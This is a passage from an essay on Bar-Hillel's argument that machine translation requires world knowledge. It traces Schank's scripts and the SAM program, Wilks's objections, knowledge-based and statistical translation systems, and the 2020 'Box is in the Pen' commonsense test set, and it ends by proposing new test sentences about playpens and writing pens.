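That sentence hardly needs a script, though. Wilks's own method could find the right sense of "order" from the fact that an omelette cannot obey a command. His next example, "John ordered scampi", is a better argument for scripts. If *scampi* is missing from the dictionary, a program with only the general sense of "order" can infer that scampi are physical objects, while a program with the script can infer that they are food.

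### What SAM could do

Schank's group at Yale University built a program, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), to test the idea. In the mid-1970s SAM had three full scripts, for restaurants, long-distance buses and subways. The restaurant script alone took up about 64,000 characters of storage.

The longest story SAM handled at that stage had nine sentences. In it, John takes a bus to New York and then the subway, where someone picks his pocket. He eats lasagna at a restaurant called Leone's, finds that he cannot pay, and has to wash dishes. SAM expanded this into 56 main events and traced the missing money to the theft, a connection the reader has to infer.

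SAM also answered questions. The course notes *Understanding Connected Text* reproduce its answers about a man who walks out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger. SAM answered "Probably" when asked whether he sat down. It also answered that he had not paid, because he was angry about the hamburger and left. The story contains neither fact. In a newspaper report of a car crash, SAM inferred that the driver was slightly injured, apparently from the statement that a hospital had treated and released him.

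Members of the group then applied the program to translation. In *Steps Toward Knowledge-Based Machine Translation*, Carbonell, Cullingford and Gershman (1981) propose a three-stage method in which a program turns the source text into a language-free representation, uses world knowledge to add what the text leaves implicit, and then generates text in the other language. They discuss translations from English into Spanish and Russian and illustrate their solutions with SAM, which by then could read "certain kinds of newspaper stories" and summarise or paraphrase them in several languages.

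SAM's paraphrases were some way from what Bar-Hillel meant by translation. They could include events that the author had left out, which Wilks called "a rather new definition of machine translation". A human translator who infers that John sat down does not add it to the text. SAM also ignored distinctions that a translator would normally keep. It matched "went into Leone's" and "walked into Leone's" with the same pattern, because the difference did not affect the script.

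The early version had other limits, which its designers acknowledged. Each script allowed only one main character. SAM stored events in a single sequence, so it could not represent a cook making lasagna while a steward poured wine. It also did not recognise that "the restaurant" referred to Leone's.

### Finding the right script

A script is useful only if the program can detect that it applies. Wilks gives the example "They stopped off to eat at a little place he knew", which doesn't contain the word "restaurant". Another of his sentences mentions a cinema, a supermarket and a restaurant, so a program would have to select one of three large scripts. It would also have to determine when to switch scripts. SAM could switch from a bus script to a subway script to a restaurant script, but the story it processed explicitly mentioned the bus and the subway.

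*Understanding Connected Text* recounts an error by FRUMP, another Yale program. Given the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere", FRUMP reported that the pope had died and that there had been an earthquake. Scripts are supposed to help a program choose the senses of words, but here the program needed the right sense of "shakes" to choose the script. People avoid the mistake easily because they know that a death does not cause an earthquake, but that fact would not naturally belong in an earthquake script.

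Schank accepted that many situations have no script. In his example, John wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. Readers see the connection although they have never met such a sequence. For these cases Schank proposed plans, which are general methods for reaching a goal. Someone who wants an object that another person controls can ask for it, give a reason, bargain, steal it, threaten the owner or use force. The program chooses among these methods by checking, for instance, whether the person is honest and whether the owner wants anything in return. Schank expected very few goals and methods to be enough.

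Plans come closer than scripts to what Bar-Hillel asked for, because they let a program interpret events that nobody has described to it in advance. The plan that explains the arsenic would also apply if John wanted to be king. But Schank judged that the knowledge about gaining power was probably too complex to start with. Like Winograd, he chose a smaller world to make the problem manageable, and worked out his example for a hungry bear in a forest.

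### Do readers need scripts?

Wilks doubted that people need scripts to understand stories. He invented a script for a male puberty rite in a remote, imaginary culture, and a story in which a boy's mother accidentally drops her *shoga* during the rite and the crowd draws back in horror. Readers without the script still understand that she has done something bad. Wilks thought they needed only a general rule that when people show alarm, someone else has probably done something wrong. Similarly, a rule that people ordering in a restaurant are normally ordering food would handle the scampi example without a full script.

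Defenders of frames replied that a program would need too many such rules to find the right one in time. Wilks answered that finding and handling the right frame was also an enormous problem, and that neither arguments nor the performance of programs had settled the question. Some defenders claimed only that scripts made understanding more efficient. That would depend on how often real texts follow the usual sequence. Wilks pointed out that scripts look much better if 90 per cent of texts follow it than if 5 per cent do.

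The puberty rite is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can understand a story without a script for it. It is a less convincing guide to translation. A reader from outside the culture does not know what a *shoga* is or why dropping it is shocking, and a translator might need to know both to find the right word. Fuller understanding could require the knowledge in the script. Bar-Hillel's sentence is easier because anyone who knows roughly how big boxes and pens are can understand it.

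### Schank's revision of 1980

Five years after introducing scripts, Schank gave up the idea that people store them whole. His reasons came from research on memory. The psychologist Gordon Bower and his colleagues had found that people confused stories about visits to the dentist with stories about visits to the doctor. If readers used a separate script for each, it was hard to see why they would confuse the two. A single script for health care would explain this confusion, but not why someone might also confuse a dentist's waiting room with an accountant's.

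Schank concluded that there is "no dentist script in memory at all", at least as a fixed list of events. People assemble one when they need it, taking the waiting room from their general knowledge of professional offices and the drill from their knowledge of dentists. Schank called the structures that hold this general knowledge "memory organization packets", or MOPs. They also store past experiences, so someone in a restaurant where customers pay before eating can recall an earlier one like it and know what to expect.

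The change made scripts more flexible and would save a designer from describing the same waiting room again for every profession. It also brought back some of the difficulty that scripts were meant to avoid, because a program with MOPs must find the right pieces and put them together before it has the inferences that a complete restaurant script supplies ready-made. Schank now wrote that there was "not one restaurant script but thousands", and he thought the set of such structures was potentially infinite. He expected people to build them up from experience, which few programs could do at the time. Bar-Hillel had left open what machines that could learn might achieve.

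### Trying a script on "The box was in the pen"

Suppose a program had to read the story of Little John with a script. This test is new and does not come from Schank. The most likely choice is a script for a small child's playtime, which "Little John" and "toy box" might activate. The script would probably include a playpen, which would also explain why the story can say "the pen" without mentioning one first, just as the restaurant script explains "the waitress". The program would then correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen.

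But it would do so without comparing sizes, so it could fail in a different setting. Suppose John's mother sits down to write a letter and cannot find her inkstand, and the next sentence is "The inkstand was in the pen". A script for writing letters would include a writing pen, so the program would choose the wrong sense. Like the thesaurus method, it would rely on which things usually go together.

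Neither script would likely contain the fact that settles the matter, because scripts describe events, not the sizes of objects. Conceptual dependency has a better place for it. If someone has put the box in the pen, that action is a PTRANS, and a designer could attach a condition that whatever goes into a container must fit inside it. The condition would apply to boxes, inkstands and cushions alike, so it would not be ad hoc. The program would still need rough sizes for the objects. In his 1975 discussion of taking things, Schank gives conditions for moving an object, such as being near it and nobody else controlling it, but he does not include whether it fits.

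Adding the condition would be easy once someone had thought of it. It would settle the sentences about the box and the inkstand, but not the earlier one about the spring, which depends on the parts of a writing pen rather than on size. Those parts would not obviously belong in either the playtime script or the letter-writing script.

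## What have later translation systems shown about the argument?

By the mid-1990s, hardly anyone working on machine translation disputed that it needed world knowledge. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, calls this "a generally accepted truth in the field". Researchers still disagreed about whether anyone could supply enough of this knowledge and whether a person had to write it down.

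### Useful but incomplete knowledge

Sergei Nirenburg, who ran a translation group at New Mexico State University, wrote in 1995 that his group shared all of Bar-Hillel's premises, including the one that a complete database of world knowledge is unattainable. He did not think this made the work pointless. A model of the world can help a program translate even if the model has gaps and nobody can prove it correct.

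Nirenburg (1989), in *New developments in knowledge-based machine translation*, describes an earlier system, KBMT-89, which translated computer installation manuals between English and Japanese. It had about a thousand concepts, connected by facts such as that a doorhandle is part of a door. A fact of the same kind would settle the meaning of the earlier sentence about the spring in the pen. If several readings of a sentence remained, or none did, the program prompted a person to decide before it continued. Nirenburg expected the resulting translations to be about as good as a human translator's.

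This is close to the partnership of machine and editor that Bar-Hillel recommended, except that the person steps in during the translation rather than after it. It is not fully automatic. The subject was also narrow, and a thousand concepts cover much more of a hardware manual than of a children's story. Macklovitch thought that programs still had either deep understanding or broad coverage and rarely both, and that this had changed little since 1960. He knew of no estimate that gave machine translation more than 5 per cent of the world market, and he attributed its small share to the cost of correcting its output.

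Nirenburg's position is compatible with Bar-Hillel's, because a partial model can be useful and still fail on a sentence that needs a fact nobody entered.

### Translation from frequencies

A group at IBM tried to do without coded knowledge, including the meanings of words. Its system, CANDIDE, translated between French and English using statistics from very large collections of text. One set of statistics, based on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages, recorded which words in one language tended to correspond to which words in the other. Another recorded which three-word sequences were common in each language, so that the program could put its output into a likely order.

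Bar-Hillel had objected to this kind of method in advance. In a passage that Nirenburg quotes, Bar-Hillel says that a machine should never make decisions by itself "on purely frequential reasons", even if the frequencies are reliable. He preferred that it offer the post-editor several renderings. He was advising on safe practice, though, and did not argue there that frequencies could never lead to the right word.

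In *Stone Soup and the French Room*, Wilks (1994) compares CANDIDE, IBM's statistical translation system, to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. According to Wilks, pure statistics translated about 40 per cent of sentences acceptably, and IBM then improved on this by adding linguistic information such as tables of word forms. He compares the statistics to the stone in the folk tale about stone soup, where all the flavour comes from the other ingredients.

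He also argued that Bar-Hillel's argument supported his own position, since it implied that good translation must eventually need some representation of knowledge. As evidence, he returned to his sentence about the soldiers who fire at the women, saying he could "simply not imagine" a serious statistical method that would work out who fell.

But Wilks conceded that any regularity, including this one, would leave statistical traces in a large enough collection of text. He doubted whether anyone could gather and use them. At the time, a program could practically consider only three words in a row, and he remarked that generating whole novels would be trivial with chains of 75,000 words. This was a limit of computing power and data, and later systems passed it.

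Two years later he was more critical of his own field. In *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation* (1996), a debate that Craig Knoblock edited, Wilks says that artificial intelligence researchers had promised large knowledge bases and produced only plausible examples, such as the one about the soldiers. The best performer on unfamiliar text was still Systran, an old commercial system whose staff had spent thirty years coding information by hand.

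By 2008 Wilks had withdrawn his criticism of the statistical method, writing in *On Whose Shoulders?* that "IBM was of course right, and had everything to teach the rest of us" (Wilks, 2008). He had also given up the assumption that data-based methods could not deal with meaning. He drew a lesson about scale and the need to get away from toy systems. That lesson concerns how a program gets its information, and a person could accept all of this and still hold that choosing the sense of *pen* takes knowledge of pens.

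Nirenburg noticed that the best chess programs contained little knowledge of strategy and still beat the ones built on expert knowledge, and he wondered whether translation would go the same way. He thought it probably would not, because language is open-ended and bilingual texts were scarce. He guessed that systems that model what people know would eventually come back into fashion, but they had not by 2020, when data-based methods were standard.

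### The test set of 2020

*The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether translation programs trained on examples had learned common sense. The test is from Chinese into English, so it does not contain Bar-Hillel's English sentence, but its design is well suited to testing his argument.

Each item is a pair of Chinese sentences that share an ambiguous word or structure, with a different reading correct in each. One such word can mean an attack on an enemy position or a sustained effort to solve a technical problem. One sentence describes an army attacking a building, and the other describes a problem being solved after two years. Each sentence comes with a right translation and a wrong one, which uses the reading that fits the other sentence. A program passes if it assigns the right translation a higher probability. Linguists and professional translators wrote 600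 such pairs, or 1,200 sentences.

Jie He and colleagues trained two programs on nine million pairs of sentences from the news. One was RNNSearch, an older type of neural network, and the other was a Transformer, the type behind today's language models. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Kind of ambiguity | Pairs | RNNSearch, sentences right | Transformer, sentences right | Transformer, both sentences of a pair right |
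|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 200 | 54% | 57% | about 20% |
| Structure, clear from the sentence alone | 225 | 57% | 66% | about 35% |
| Structure, clear only from added context | 175 | 55% | 57% | about 21% |
| All | 600 | 56% | 60% | about 26% |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from its figures. He and colleagues call a program consistent on a pair if it gets both sentences right or both wrong. On ambiguous words the Transformer was consistent only 26 per cent of the time. In the other 74 per cent it got one right and one wrong, so it preferred the same sense in both sentences. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got both right in about 20 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

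A program would produce this pattern if it usually favoured the sense that was more common in its training data and made little use of the rest of the sentence. Bar-Hillel had warned against this. The score for single sentences doesn't reveal the problem, because a program that always chooses the same sense gets half of them right.

The paper also contains evidence that text can teach more than this. In most cases a reader can tell the right translation from the wrong one from the English alone, because only one makes sense. He and colleagues gave 1,124 such cases to language models trained on large amounts of general text but not on translation. Nobody had given the best model, BERT-large, any facts about armies or buildings, but it preferred the sensible version 71 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time where the ambiguity was in a word. They caution against comparing these scores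 directly with those of the translation programs, because the procedure was different.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, later confirmed that translation programs handle common sense better when they start from a model already trained on general text. The Transformer's score was also still rising when He and colleagues ran out of training data. Their figures describe small systems from 2020, so they don't show what the large language models of 2026 can do.

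*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models use context better when they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bar-Hillel used the example of the eight chairs to argue that people work facts out when they need them. A model that reasons before it translates could do the same, for instance by working out what would fit into a pen.

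*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) studies sentences that have more than one plausible reading. It collects 50 translations of each sentence from models in the Qwen family and examines how much their meanings vary. Ambiguous sentences should produce more variety than unambiguous ones. Asking a model whether a sentence is ambiguous is a poor test, because it may answer yes and then translate the sentence as if it had only one meaning. Detecting ambiguity would matter for a phrase like "slow neutrons and protons", since even a physicist cannot always tell whether the protons are slow. An unsure translator can ask the author, but a program that picks one reading without comment gives its users no warning, which was Bar-Hillel's main worry about smooth output.

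### Can a program learn about the world from text?

Bar-Hillel's answer to Weaver, that authors leave out what their readers already know, suggests that a system could not learn the relative sizes of pens and playpens from text. The answer holds for a single book, but a language model learns from millions of texts, and one author may mention in passing what another leaves out. A shop gives the dimensions of a playpen, a parent complains that it fills the living room, and a detective in a story clips a pen into his pocket. None of these texts is meant to explain relative sizes, but together they contain enough information to work them out.

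Bar-Hillel had once hoped for something a little like this. Macklovitch quotes him as having "entertained some hopes" that computers could make up for their lack of knowledge by exploiting the redundancy of texts better than people do. By 1962 he had decided that such methods had limits that "definitely block the way" to high-quality translation. He was thinking of formal clues in the text to be translated, though, not of what a machine might learn beforehand from other texts. He called speculation about learning machines premature, which was sound in 1962, and Wilks and Schank did not try this approach in the 1970s either.

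If a language model reliably chose the right sense of *pen* in the box sentence, the inkstand sentence and others like them, that would refute Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could do so, however the model works. It would not refute his claim that the choice requires world knowledge. If the model has learned how big boxes and pens usually are, it succeeds because it has the knowledge Bar-Hillel said a translator must have, and his mistake would have been to think that a machine could not acquire it.

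In their obituary of Wilks, Tait and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that today's systems succeed by learning, on their own, a hidden language of meaning like the one he and others tried to write by hand. This is a guess about what happens inside the models, and correct translations alone cannot confirm it.

### Knowledge or word patterns?

Others deny that such programs know anything about the world. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued in *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) that machine translation has always been an attempt to "decode" text while avoiding the question of what understanding is. On this view, a program that writes the French word for a playpen has found a pattern among words without knowing anything about boxes.

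This only partly supports Bar-Hillel. If word patterns were enough to choose the right sense wherever a human translator can, choosing would not require world knowledge, and his main premise would be false. On the sceptics' account, his premise holds only if word patterns fail in some of these cases, and a test can show whether they do.

He and colleagues found that word patterns do explain some successes. Many of their structural cases are easy for a program that has learned which words go together, such as *leg* and *table*. The sentence about the box is also a poor test now, because researchers have been printing it with its solution since 1960 and a model's training data may include the answer.

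A better test would use new sentences, and in half of them the obvious word associations would suggest the wrong meaning. The four new sentences below show how this might work. In each, a child's playpen and a fountain pen are in the same room.

| Sentence | Natural reading | What the associated words suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Her ink cartridge was in the pen | writing pen | writing pen |
| Her inkstand was in the pen | playpen | writing pen |
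| His toy box was in the pen | playpen | playpen |
| The wizard shrank the toy box and screwed the cap back on. The box was in the pen | writing pen | playpen |

A program that chooses by topic gets two of the four right, and so does one that always chooses the playpen. To get all four right, a program must account for which objects fit inside which. The last case, a version of the fairy tale Bar-Hillel mentioned in 1960, also requires it to account for the change in the box's size. A high score on hundreds of such sets about different objects would be hard to explain by a few lucky associations.

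*CRoW* (2023) is a collection of common-sense tests that includes translation. Its annotators write down which piece of common sense a wrong translation violates. Other people can then write new sentences that depend on the same fact and test whether a model lacks it or only failed on one phrasing.

A model with a perfect score would be drawing the same inferences as a reader in the same circumstances, which is all Bar-Hillel asked for. If a sceptic still said that the model was using patterns, only subtler ones, the disagreement would be about what the word *knowledge* means. A few mistakes would not prove the sceptic right either, because Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator. Translators should therefore take the same test, as Masterman demanded in 1959.
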